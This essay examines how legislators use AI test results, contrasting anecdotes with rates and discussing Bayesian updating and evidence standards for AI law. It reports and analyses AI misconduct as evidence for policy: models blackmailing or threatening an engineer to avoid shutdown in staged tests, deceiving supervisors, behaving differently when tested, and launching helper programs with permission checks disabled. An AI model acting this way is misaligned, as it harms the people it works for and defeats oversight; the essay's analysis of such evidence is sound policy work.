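# Anecdote and systematic evidence in legislators' use of AI test results

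## AI test results and how legislatures can use them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and so do a few government institutes and independent research groups. They test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether it is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Legislators, chiefly in the United States, now quote some of the results in hearings, letters and arguments for bills. They mostly retell a few striking stories and seldom cite measured frequencies or formal risk thresholds. It is much harder to determine whether the results have changed any legislator's position or vote than whether legislators mention them.

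### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had failed every attempt at one hacking exercise. He said an updated R1 solved it about 40% of the time.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to the updated R1, which refused 4 of them. One of Anthropic's own models refused 12 and another refused 13. Knowing the answer is a capability, while giving it to anyone who asks is a propensity. A model may know the answer and refuse to give it, or be willing to answer but get the chemistry wrong. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose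 AI already uses this distinction and says developers must consider propensities, such as a tendency to make up facts, as well as capabilities.

Some capability tests score people instead of models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one in which some participants attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without the model, for example with an ordinary internet connection. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's contribution.

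Developers publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic describes the tests it ran before launch and explains why it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use, with blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those blocks, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

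A reader can take three sorts of finding from a system card:

- An *episode* is one test run or incident retold as a story, without how often it happened or out of how many tries. "The model tried to hide its work from a supervisor" is an episode.
- A *rate* is how often a behaviour occurred, as a share of a stated number of trials. R1's 4 refusals in 24 questions make a rate of 17%.
- A *threshold result* is a finding that a model has, has not, or may have reached a level of capability that its developer or a law set in advance. "We cannot rule out that this model would help a novice build a biological weapon" is a threshold result of the "may have" kind.

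The last example is close to life. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests of just this sort. The companies had not found that the models could give such help. They had failed to show that the models could not, and they treated that as reason enough for precaution. (Clark's testimony also contains the phrase "refusal threshold", for the 50% of dangerous questions that Anthropic expects a model to turn down. That is a pass mark for behaviour, and a different thing from a capability level.)

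### Staged tests, accidents and misuse

Three kinds of event sound alike in a speech: a model does something alarming in a situation researchers built to see whether it would, a test goes wrong and has unplanned effects, or a person uses a model to do harm in the real world. Even careful witnesses blur them. Clark's testimony put a staged test, in which a Claude model tried to blackmail a fictional executive, under the heading "Accident Risks". Clark did tell the committee that the setting was an extreme experiment and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world.

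A staged test provides evidence of how an AI system tends to behave under conditions that researchers designed. The researchers can run the same scenario repeatedly and measure how often the behavior occurs. Nobody is in danger during the test, and legislators cannot determine from the result alone how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory.

An accident during a test is usually reported without the number of tests run, but it can still affect a developer's assessment of risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is some reason to think such accidents deserve legislators' attention too.

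Cases of misuse are evidence about the people who use AI models as well as about the models. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks, and they warn that there is little systematic data on how common most AI harms are. The public learns only about the misuse that companies detect and choose to disclose.

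The distinction between staged results, accidents and misuse matters when drafting a law because each supports a different response. A worrying staged result is a reason for more testing, or for a duty to publish tests. An accident is a reason for rules on how laboratories contain the models they are testing, and misuse is a reason for limits on access and for policing. A member who cites a staged test as though it were an attack may support a remedy for a different problem.

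### One test, told two ways

In a hypothetical test, researchers give a model the job of sorting email at a made-up firm. One message shows that an engineer plans to switch the model off on Friday, and another shows that the same engineer has padded some expense claims. The researchers run the scenario 100 times with identical instructions. In 88 runs the model sorts the email, sometimes objecting politely to the shutdown. In the other 12 it writes to the engineer and threatens to expose the padded claims.

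Someone could honestly report the same log files as an episode ("the model threatened an engineer") or as a rate ("in 12 of 100 runs, under these conditions, the model threatened an engineer").

The shorter sentence would also be true if the count were 1 or 99. It would still be true if the count fell from 12 to 1 when the researchers deleted one line of the instructions, perhaps a line telling the model to protect its goals whatever the consequences. Someone who hears only about the episode cannot tell these cases apart, even though they need different responses. If one line of instructions accounts for most of the threats, a developer might prevent many of them by warning customers against similar lines.

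The rate has limits of its own. With 100 runs, ordinary sampling error puts the underlying figure anywhere between about 7% and 20%. Nor is 12% the chance that a model in somebody's office will threaten the staff. That chance is a product:

chance of a threat in use = chance that such a situation arises × chance of a threat once it has

If one deployment in a million involved a situation like the invented scene, a 12% rate would mean roughly one threat for every eight million deployments. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the real rate could differ, and it is hard to know beforehand whether it would be higher or lower.

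Individual episodes can also be good evidence, because for some failures a single case is enough to show a problem. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* separates failures that one should expect at some low rate from failures where every instance is a problem. Its summary of the card includes a behaviour with a rate below 0.01%, in which Mythos 5.1 launched helper programs with their permission checks disabled. Over ten million tasks, that rate could still mean as many as a thousand cases. A legislator's account of such a failure is incomplete without both the rate and the scale of use.

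### Where evidence can enter a legislature

A test result can make a difference at five points, and each leaves a different trace.

The *agenda* is the short list of problems that a legislature attends to. A test result can help put AI on the agenda, especially if it is, or coincides with, a sudden, visible event of the kind political scientists call a focusing event. New hearings, new working groups and first bills on a subject are signs that it has reached the agenda.

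At a *hearing*, members of a committee question witnesses in public. They use evidence in their questions and speeches, and the transcript records it. Transcripts are therefore the easiest place to find AI test results, but it is hard to tell from them how the results affected members' decisions, since members often arrive with their minds made up.

*Bill text* is better evidence of whether legislators used test results, because drafters have to decide which models a law covers, what developers must test for and what happens if a model fails. If a clause changes between two dated drafts in a way that matches a test result, that change is about the best evidence a legislature leaves that it used the result.

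A member's *stated position* appears in speeches, letters, interviews and bill sponsorship. It can shift well before a vote, or even if no vote is ever held, as is the case for most bills in the US Congress.

The *vote* is the most visible decision and is subject to the most competing influences, including party leaders, constituents, donors and bargains over unrelated bills. A vote on a large package also shows little about a legislator's view of any one clause.

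Timing matters across the five. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, the sociologist Carol Weiss observed that policymakers are more likely to be open to new information early in the life of an issue. Ouimet (2023) reports a similar pattern in *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures?*, a systematic review of 21 studies, most of them American. Legislators use research more when they have not yet formed an opinion, and less when an issue is polarised and prominent. By that reasoning, legislators ought to have been more open to research on AI while few of them had a settled view of it, and ought to become less open as the parties take sides. This prediction still needs checking, because none of the evidence behind it concerns AI.

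Legislators rarely get AI test results directly from a system card. Weiss listed staff, expert commissions, the press, interest groups and networks of specialists as the usual channels for research. She found that legislators were more comfortable with evidence an interest group used in an argument than with the same kind of evidence from a self-described neutral researcher, whose motives they could not identify. In her account, an AI developer testifying about its own model is an unusual case because it is both the researcher and the interest group.

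### Three uses of evidence

Policy scholars have argued for decades over what it means to "use" research. Weiss's 1979 article, the standard starting point, distinguishes seven meanings, as AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sets out. Later writers mostly use a shorter list of three, based on her ideas.

*Instrumental use* means that evidence changes a specific decision. It corresponds to Weiss's "problem-solving" model. Suppose a committee plans to exempt small AI models from a reporting duty. A capability evaluation then shows that one small model finds software flaws as well as the large ones do, and the committee drops the exemption. Weiss thought such cases were uncommon and mostly limited to low-level decisions. They need a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a question that information can settle. The findings must be clear, arrive on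 time and not conflict with strong political interests. AI test results are often not clear enough, because a finding such as "we could not rule it out" is hard to turn into a statutory clause.

*Conceptual use* means that evidence changes how people understand a problem, but no single decision can be traced to it. Weiss called this "enlightenment". For example, a member who has always thought of AI risk as criminals using chatbots might read several propensity evaluations and start asking witnesses whether developers can keep their own systems under control. The member's votes may not change for years. Conaway, writing about education policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. It does not always improve understanding. Weiss warned that sensational findings can crowd out sound ones and that false generalisations spread along with true ones. This warning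 applies to AI testing, where the best-known results circulate as stories.

*Symbolic use* means citing evidence to support a position one already holds. An example is a senator who has sponsored an AI licensing bill for two years and opens a speech with the engineer and the threat. The label covers Weiss's "political" model and part of her "tactical" one, though its boundaries vary by author. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) groups tactical, political and symbolic use together, whereas the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) separates tactical use from purely ritual use. In Ouimet's review, most of the studies of legislatures observed symbolic or tactical use.

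Criticism of symbolic use is partly unfair. Weiss noted that research is more likely to affect an outcome when committed partisans take it up. The National Research Council adds that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore. An anecdote that a senator uses only to support a settled position might therefore persuade a colleague who had no view. For that colleague the use would be instrumental, or at least conceptual, even though the senator's position did not change. The labels describe how a particular person uses a finding in a particular decision, so all three can apply to the same finding.

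### "Changed" and "decorated"

The three uses help frame the question of whether any AI test result has changed a legislator's position or vote, or whether such results have only supported views that members already held. They cannot settle a case by themselves. The National Research Council points out that the uses are hard to separate in practice, that nobody can observe a policymaker's thinking, and that policymakers themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used what they knew. Any judgment about whether a result changed a member's position or vote therefore has to rest on recorded evidence.

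Influence here means that a position, a bill's text or a vote differs from what it would have been without the test result. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) describes instrumental use in much the same way, as decisions that users would not otherwise have made. To say that a result changed a member's position, one needs a record of what the member had said, sponsored or voted for before learning of the result, and a later departure from it, such as a dropped objection, an amendment or a vote the other way. The dated record must also tie the departure to the result better than to obvious rival explanations, such as pressure from party leaders or a deal. A member with no earlier position who takes a first one because of a test also counts, though the case is weaker, since the member might have taken that position anyway.

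A result *decorated* a position if the member already held the position, kept it, and added the result to the reasons for it. Some cases are neither decoration nor a changed position but are still worth recording. A member may hold the same view but fight harder for it, which is a change of effort, or describe the problem in new terms but vote as before, which is conceptual use.

Citations don't reliably show whether research influenced a policy. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) examined where and how 86 Australian policy documents on childhood obesity cited research. Most often, the citation supported an argument or a choice of solution. The researchers could not always establish why officials had cited a study or whether it had influenced anything, and they found that officials had also considered research they didn't cite. Most of the documents came from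 health agencies, which have more time for reading than legislators do and less need to win arguments in public, so the gap between citing research and using it is probably wider in a legislature.

Landry and colleagues describe research use as a six-rung ladder, with citation on the third rung and influence on decisions on the fifth, each rung building on the one below. That order suits the academics whose work they were tracking, but legislators can skip rungs. Suppose two senators read out the same sentence about the engineer. One sponsored the bill from its first day, and the other opposed it until the week the system card appeared. Counting quotations would give both the same score. It would give zero to a third senator who read the card, quietly withdrew an amendment that would have gutted the bill, and never mentioned the test.

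## What theory says about when evidence changes a vote

Political scientists disagree about how legislators use evidence. Some think legislators want to know what a policy will do, and learn from sources they trust. Others think legislators mostly look for support for a choice they have already made, or react more to blame and disaster than to probabilities. A useful benchmark for comparing these accounts is how much a legislator who only wanted the right answer should change their view after hearing an AI test result.

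### How far a story should move an open-minded legislator

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that some risk from AI is serious, and will vote for a bill if that estimate rises above 50%. A witness then describes an episode in which a model deceived its supervisor. To revise the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the legislator must also judge how likely the committee was to hear such a story if the risk is serious, and how likely if the risk is slight.

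Say these are 0.9 and 0.6. The second number is high because testers search for bad behaviour and report the worst they find, so some alarming story would probably have turned up anyway. Then:

chance that the risk is serious = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

The legislator should worry more and still vote no. Now replace the story with evidence that is four times likelier if the risk is serious, say 0.8 against 0.2:

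chance that the risk is serious = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

That changes the vote. Only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters, and it is 1.5 for the story and 4 for the stronger evidence. A legislator who starts at 30% needs a ratio of at least 7 to 3, or about 2.3, to reach 50%. Legislators who start elsewhere need more or less:

| Belief before | After the story (ratio 1.5) | After the stronger evidence (ratio 4) |
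|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 30% | 39% | 63% |
| 45% | 55% | 77% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% |

The story changes only the vote of the member who was already close to the threshold. The member at 10% learns a good deal from the stronger evidence but still votes no. So weak evidence can change a vote, and a member whose vote stays the same may still have taken the evidence into account.

Selective reporting can greatly weaken a story as evidence. Suppose the model misbehaves in any one test scenario with a probability of 10% if the risk is serious and 4% if it is slight. If researchers pick one scenario in advance, run it once and see misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, and the legislator's probability of serious risk rises from 30% to about 52%, just enough to vote yes. If they instead try 22 scenarios and tell the committee about one in which the model misbehaved, the chance of finding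 at least one such case is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90 if the risk is serious and 1 − 0.96²² ≈ 0.59 if it is slight, roughly the 0.9 and 0.6 of the example. With 100 scenarios, both chances exceed 98%, and the same story raises the legislator's probability by less than half a percentage point.

The witness can correct most of this by saying how many of the 22 scenarios went wrong. If 1 did, the legislator's belief should fall to about 22%, because a serious risk would usually have produced more failures. If 3 did, it should rise to about 66%.

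Several stories can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Two stories with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would bring the legislator to 49%, and a third to 59%. But five retellings of one experiment count only once, and a legislator needs some knowledge of the field to notice that they are retellings.

### What a single instance can establish

A single story is often weak evidence that a risk is serious, but it is much stronger evidence against a claim that something never happens. If a developer assures a committee that its models never deceive their users, one well-documented case of deception refutes the assurance, however confident the committee was beforehand. This is true even if the case came from a selective search that took ten thousand attempts. The developer can only dispute whether the case happened as described or whether the assurance covered such an artificial setting.

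The same instance shows that the frequency is above zero and nothing more. Much therefore depends on which question is before the legislature:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is it true that the model cannot do this? | One instance |
| Should a bill's definition of a reportable incident cover this behaviour? | One instance |
| Is there a reason to make developers test for it? | One instance, and some idea of what the tests cost |
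| Is the new version safer than the old one? | Rates from the same test on both |
| What failure rate should the law tolerate? | A rate, and the number of uses |
| Does AI make an attack easier than a search engine does? | A comparison of people working with and without the model |
| Is a safeguard worth its price? | The rate in real use, the harm per case, and the share the safeguard prevents |

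A single example can settle a question about what a model can do more often than one about what it tends to do. A model that has written one working exploit can write exploits, and an attacker who can retry easily may need only one success. A propensity matters mostly because of how often the behavior occurs, unless a single occurrence would be a disaster.

Tests that find no failures prove less than tests that find some. If a behaviour never appears in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For example, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. This is one reason developers write that they "could not rule out" a danger, and why a legislator who waits for proof of safety may wait indefinitely.

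### Learning from people who want something

Legislators rarely make this calculation alone, because they get their evidence from colleagues and witnesses who have preferences of their own. Informational theories of legislatures start from that problem. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) models a committee and its parent chamber that start out equally unsure what a policy will do. The committee can spend resources to find out. The chamber sees whether the committee has done so, but not what it learned.

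If the chamber can then rewrite the committee's bill freely, a committee whose goals differ from the chamber's has reason to make its proposals vague, so that the chamber can infer only roughly what the committee knows. The chamber discounts the proposals, and the committee gains so little from expertise that it often doesn't acquire any. The model explains the old puzzle of why a majority in the US House of Representatives would vote for rules that stop it from amending committee bills. Such rules give the committee more influence and therefore a reason to learn. The chamber benefits unless the two sides want very different things or expertise is too hard to acquire.

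Krehbiel, in *Information and Legislative Organization*, developed the idea into a general account of Congress, against the view that members organise the institution mainly to trade favours. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found some support for this account in House roll calls. Bills from sponsors with no marked bias tended to go to roughly unbiased committees, and bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to go through under a rule that bars amendments. These results are evidence about how the House arranges its work, but they don't show that any particular finding changed a member's mind.

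Applied to AI tests, the theory implies that the messenger matters about as much as the result. A member should learn more from a system card when an ally reads it out than when an opponent does. A witness who badly wants a bill would recount a frightening test whether or not the risk was serious, so the two likelihoods in the earlier example move closer together. If an opponent of the bill admits that a test result worries them, that is stronger evidence because the likelihood ratio is high. Developers' motives are harder to judge. Bad news about their own product looks like testimony against interest, but it also advertises how powerful the product is and may support rules that burden competitors more. The theory also gives public testing institutes a role, because committees acquire more expertise when it is easier to obtain.

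Esterling (2004) argues in *The Political Economy of Expertise* that interest groups push Congress to assess research, to enact policies likely to work and to avoid those with too great a risk of failure. A short academic profile from UMass, *Kevin M. Esterling*, explains that policy research can mobilise the groups that support a reform and demobilise those that oppose it. A test result could therefore change votes without changing any legislator's mind about AI. For example, a trade association might drop its opposition because of the result, and members who had feared the association would then feel free to vote yes. To find this kind of influence, researchers would need to read lobbying letters from before and after the result as well as speeches. Esterling (2007) argues in *Buying Expertise* that groups tend to give campaign money to members with a high capacity to develop effective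 policy, which over the long run rewards members for building that capacity.

Esterling's argument is difficult to apply to AI because it concerns research on whether a policy will work, while AI tests measure the problem. A propensity evaluation can show that a model deceives its supervisor in 12% of runs without showing whether licensing, audits or liability would reduce that rate. A legislator can therefore accept every result in a system card and still reasonably doubt that a bill would work.

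Posner and Conlan (2013), in *The Politics of Expertise in Contemporary Policymaking*, give examples of experts prevailing over organised interests. The best known is the 1986 tax reform, in which Congress cut many tax breaks that most observers had thought untouchable. Tax specialists broadly agreed on the problem and the solution, and leaders in both parties could adopt the plan without abandoning their own coalitions. AI specialists are further from agreement on both.

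Posner and Conlan also note that politicians search harder for information when an issue is prominent and contested, while Ouimet's review found that legislators used research less on polarised issues. These patterns are compatible if politicians are searching for support for positions they already hold. Posner and Conlan expect this, saying that as politics polarises, people value analysis as much for defending entrenched positions as for any new ideas in it.

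### Starting from the conclusion

In motivated reasoning, a person judges evidence by whether it suits a conclusion they already favour. In the Bayesian example, a motivated reasoner sets the two likelihoods to produce that conclusion, instead of estimating them first and then working out what to believe.

Suppose a supporter of the bill starts out 60% confident that a model is unsafe, an opponent starts at 30%, and both hear the same story about its behavior. The supporter thinks a safe model would hardly ever behave this way, so he puts the probability of the behavior at 0.9 if the model is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe, and moves to 87%. The opponent thinks researchers can make any model misbehave, so he puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.85 and moves to 31%. The same story has widened the gap between them from 30 points to 56. If a reassuring test follows a month later, they may switch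 approaches, with the opponent trusting laboratory tests and the supporter pointing out that models can detect when they are being tested.

Each of those objections is reasonable on its own, so motivated reasoning is hard to prove in a single case. A person with good reason to think a risk is slight should be somewhat suspicious of a surprising report. A member shows motivated reasoning by accepting a test design when the result is welcome and rejecting the same design when it isn't. Experimenters can set up that comparison, but the public record seldom contains one.

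Anecdotes leave more room for motivated reasoning than rates do, because a story that omits the instructions, the number of runs or the comparison model lets listeners decide for themselves how strong the evidence is. A rate leaves them less room, although they can still dispute whether it applies outside the laboratory. If motivated reasoning is common among legislators, AI stories should mostly strengthen positions that members already hold, and change votes mainly among members who don't have one.

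Governments often fail to act on research, including research they commissioned. The usual explanations are electoral pressure, officials who lack the time or skill to absorb findings, and researchers who write for each other. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell, who studies how governments use research on immigration, accepts that each explanation is partly true but objects that none explains why governments keep paying for the research. She argues that research is valuable to them for other reasons. It can have a *legitimising* function, where an organisation gains authority from being seen to consult experts, and a *substantiating* function, where findings lend weight to a particular policy and undermine its rivals. The literature classes both as symbolic use.

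The theory specifies when to expect each use of evidence and what signs would reveal it. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell 2008) distinguishes organisations judged by the effects of their actions from those judged by their talk and decisions. A legislature looks like the second sort, which should tend towards legitimising use. However, Boswell was writing about bureaucracies, chiefly the European Commission, and described the case study as a first check of plausibility. Substantiating use should appear where policy is contested and the contestants accept that facts can settle the matter. The dispute over whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen is of that kind. The dispute over whether Washington should override state AI laws is largely about values and power, so test results should count for less in it.

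Officials who use research to improve their decisions take an intensive interest in it and have no particular wish to publicise that they use it. Officials who want to substantiate a position care about the topic and the headline finding, pay little attention to method, and publicise selectively. By that standard, a member who quotes the threat to the engineer and never asks how many runs there were is substantiating a position. The inference is weak in a hearing, though, because a member with a few minutes for questions may leave out the method even if it interests them. Behaviour out of public view, such as a staff request for the full test report, would be better evidence.

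### Blame and disaster

A finding can also affect a vote by changing whom people hold responsible for a risk, even if it doesn't change their estimate of that risk. Deborah Stone made this argument in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). A bad condition becomes a political problem when people can attribute it to human action, so political opponents compete to assign its cause.

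The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises Stone's four categories of causes. An *accidental* cause is fate or luck, as with an earthquake. An *intentional* cause is someone who knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. An *inadvertent* cause is a deliberate act with unintended consequences, often due to carelessness. A *mechanical* cause is something with no will of its own, such as a machine or a rigid routine, that carries out someone's will.

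The test in which a model threatens an engineer can support any of four causal explanations. In the accidental explanation, the threat was a fluke of one odd prompt. In the intentional one, the developer knew about the behaviour and shipped the product anyway. In the inadvertent one, the developer trained the model to pursue goals and failed to foresee that it would pursue them this way. In the mechanical one, the model carried out an instruction that a human wrote into the test. The accidental explanation gives legislators no problem to address through law, while the inadvertent one suggests duties of care and testing.

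Many retellings make the model itself the culprit, as in "the AI decided to blackmail him". That is gripping, but it leaves out any person or company on whom a statute could place a duty. On Stone's account, such a story should do more to raise alarm than to move a specific bill until someone adds one. The blame is the same whether the model does this in 12% or 90% of runs, unless the rate is high enough to show that the developer must have known.

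Theories of focusing events emphasise timing. They grew out of the work of John Kingdon, who described problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as separate streams that occasionally meet. When they do, a "window of opportunity" opens and a bill that has sat untouched for years can pass. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. It says they expose failures and mobilise people to address those failures, though their effects differ between periods and policy fields.

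Some disasters affect policy much more than others. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Visible damage made a large difference. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland links to its intangible effects and to already highly polarised politics.

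A staged AI test falls well short even of Three Mile Island. Nothing happened to anyone, there is nothing to photograph, and the only date is the date of publication. If the comparison holds, test results alone should produce hearings and headlines more readily than laws, and a modest real-world accident should do more than an alarming laboratory finding. A test could still matter when an accident happens, because legislators looking for an explanation and a remedy will tend to take those already in circulation, and a test published a year earlier may supply both. People would still argue over what the accident meant, just as they argue over tests. Birkland (2019) later questioned the assumption that an event becomes less ambiguous because it happened at a known time and place.

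### How much evidence should come before a law

The legislator in the example had a threshold of 50%, and nothing yet has explained why. A voter who weighs the two possible mistakes would set it like this:

threshold = cost of a needless law ÷ (cost of a needless law + cost of lacking a needed one)

If passing a needless law is as harmful as failing to pass a needed one, a legislator should vote yes when the probability that the law is needed is above 50%. If the needless law would do only a ninth as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%, and a legislator who puts the probability at 30% should vote yes before hearing any test result. If the needless law would do three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and even the stronger evidence in the example, which raises the probability to 63%, isn't enough. Much of the argument over "evidence-based AI policy" is about this threshold, though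 participants rarely state it as a number.

The demand for a high standard of evidence became prominent in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill in a letter, writing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both as part of a broad coalition. The coalition also includes Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics, who argued in a 2024 article that highly committal policies should have to meet a high evidentiary standard.

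Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a high bar for evidence would systematically neglect certain risks. Companies disclose selectively. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and industry funds or employs many of them.

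There is no data on an unprecedented harm until it happens. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%, by the reasoning given earlier for clean trials. If legislators wait for a documented case of a mass-casualty harm, they can act only after the casualties have occurred. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

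Their remedy depends on distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They say that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which costs less and produces the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of them fully in place, and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

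This argument is good but less convincing on costs, which Casper and colleagues treat as close to negligible for a rule such as registration. Fifteen duties together cost more than one, and third-party audits cost more than filing a form. They also concede that the information might later lead to stricter rules, but reply that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. A company that expects stricter rules will still fight the reporting duty, so a process bill may meet substantive opposition.

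Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors restated the case for evidence in July 2025, and by then the two camps had come closer than their titles suggest. They acknowledged the tobacco precedent and recommended incentives for testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices and results, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. All of these resemble items on the list of fifteen. They still emphasized *marginal* risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. This standard is demanding because no episode can meet it.

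The remaining dispute is mainly about what the default should be while the evidence is poor, and whether politicians who ask for more evidence will act when it arrives. Casper and colleagues also alleged that five of the seventeen original authors had not disclosed industry ties; the 2025 restatement lists such ties.

Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included both Bommasani and Casper, call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some risks, such as those from AI-generated media, are now well documented in the real world. The evidence for others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, comes only from laboratory studies, modelling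 and theory. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", because test results before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. They make no policy recommendations, so either camp can cite them.

Legislators face the dilemma most sharply when they are considering a costly law, such as a ban, and the evidence consists of staged tests. Justifying a ban requires rates and comparisons that may not be available for years.

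Bommasani and co-authors suggest agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which response, an approach borrowed from fields such as fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about *when* a dangerous capability will appear might still agree on what to do if it does. Such a rule would also restrain motivated reasoning, since members would have to say what a result means before they know whether they like it. It works only if a test result can clearly meet or fail to meet the trigger.

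## Experiments comparing stories with statistics

Randomised experiments can test some of these theories' predictions. Researchers give one group a story and another group figures or expert information on the same subject, then compare what the groups do or believe. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference larger than sampling error should come from the material. Several teams have run such experiments on legislators and other officials, and one experiment concerned AI.

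### An e-mail experiment on AI policy

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which two political scientists worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to e-mail more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a narrative about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Each kind of message had two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics.

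In a shorter account of the study, Schiff and Schiff describe two of the narratives, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and narratives raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so the absolute gap between the two is small. If 10% of control offices had engaged, for example, 12.8% would have engaged with expert information and 13.4% with narratives. With roughly 2,450 offices in each group, sampling error on that gap would be about two percentage points either way, so the experiment found no clear difference between the two approaches. Schiff and Schiff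 were surprised that narratives did so well on such a technical subject, but expert information did about as well, which counts against the idea that legislators respond to AI only through stories.

The experiment measured clicks, which show attention but not anyone's position on a bill. Attention matters mostly for getting a subject onto the agenda. An opponent of AI regulation might click on a story about a wrongful arrest as readily as a supporter would, and an aide may well have clicked instead of the legislator.

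The timing probably helped both kinds of message. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which fits Weiss's observation about timing. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more. The ethical and economic versions did equally well regardless of party, but the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. The same two researchers, Schiff and Schiff, later worked with Jacobson to study how AI became partisan. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describes early US policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan. A repeat of the experiment today might find that members engage mainly with stories that fit their party's views.

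Neither message was much like an AI test result. The Williams case was a real event with a victim, and rivalry with China is more a theme than a single incident. The experiment did not compare how offices responded to "the model threatened an engineer" and "in 12 of 100 runs, the model threatened an engineer".

### Policy briefs with stories or data

In an older trial, published in 2011, Ross Brownson, a public health researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, and co-authors asked officials directly what they would use. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016) later reviewed six trials, including this one.

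Brownson's team wrote four short briefs on mammography screening. Two featured statements with percentages and two featured personal stories, and within each pair one brief used state-level data and the other local data. All four contained the same recommendations and the same figures on uninsured women, breast cancer deaths and the benefits of mammograms. Because the story briefs also included these statistics, the trial tested the effect of putting a story first more than the effect of replacing statistics with a story.

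A total of 291 state legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators each read and rated one brief between February and December 2009. *State Legislators' Work on Public Health-Related Issues* (Dodson, Stamatakis and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper, lists the six states as Mississippi, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. The researchers chose them to vary in population and in which party controlled the legislature.

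All three groups found every brief clear and credible, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5. They differed in how likely they said they were to use the briefs. Legislators gave 4.1 to the brief with state-level data and 3.1 to the story with state-level data, while staff favored the story, giving it 3.4 and the data brief 2.5. The team reported significant differences only for these two groups. Across all readers, the four briefs scored almost the same.

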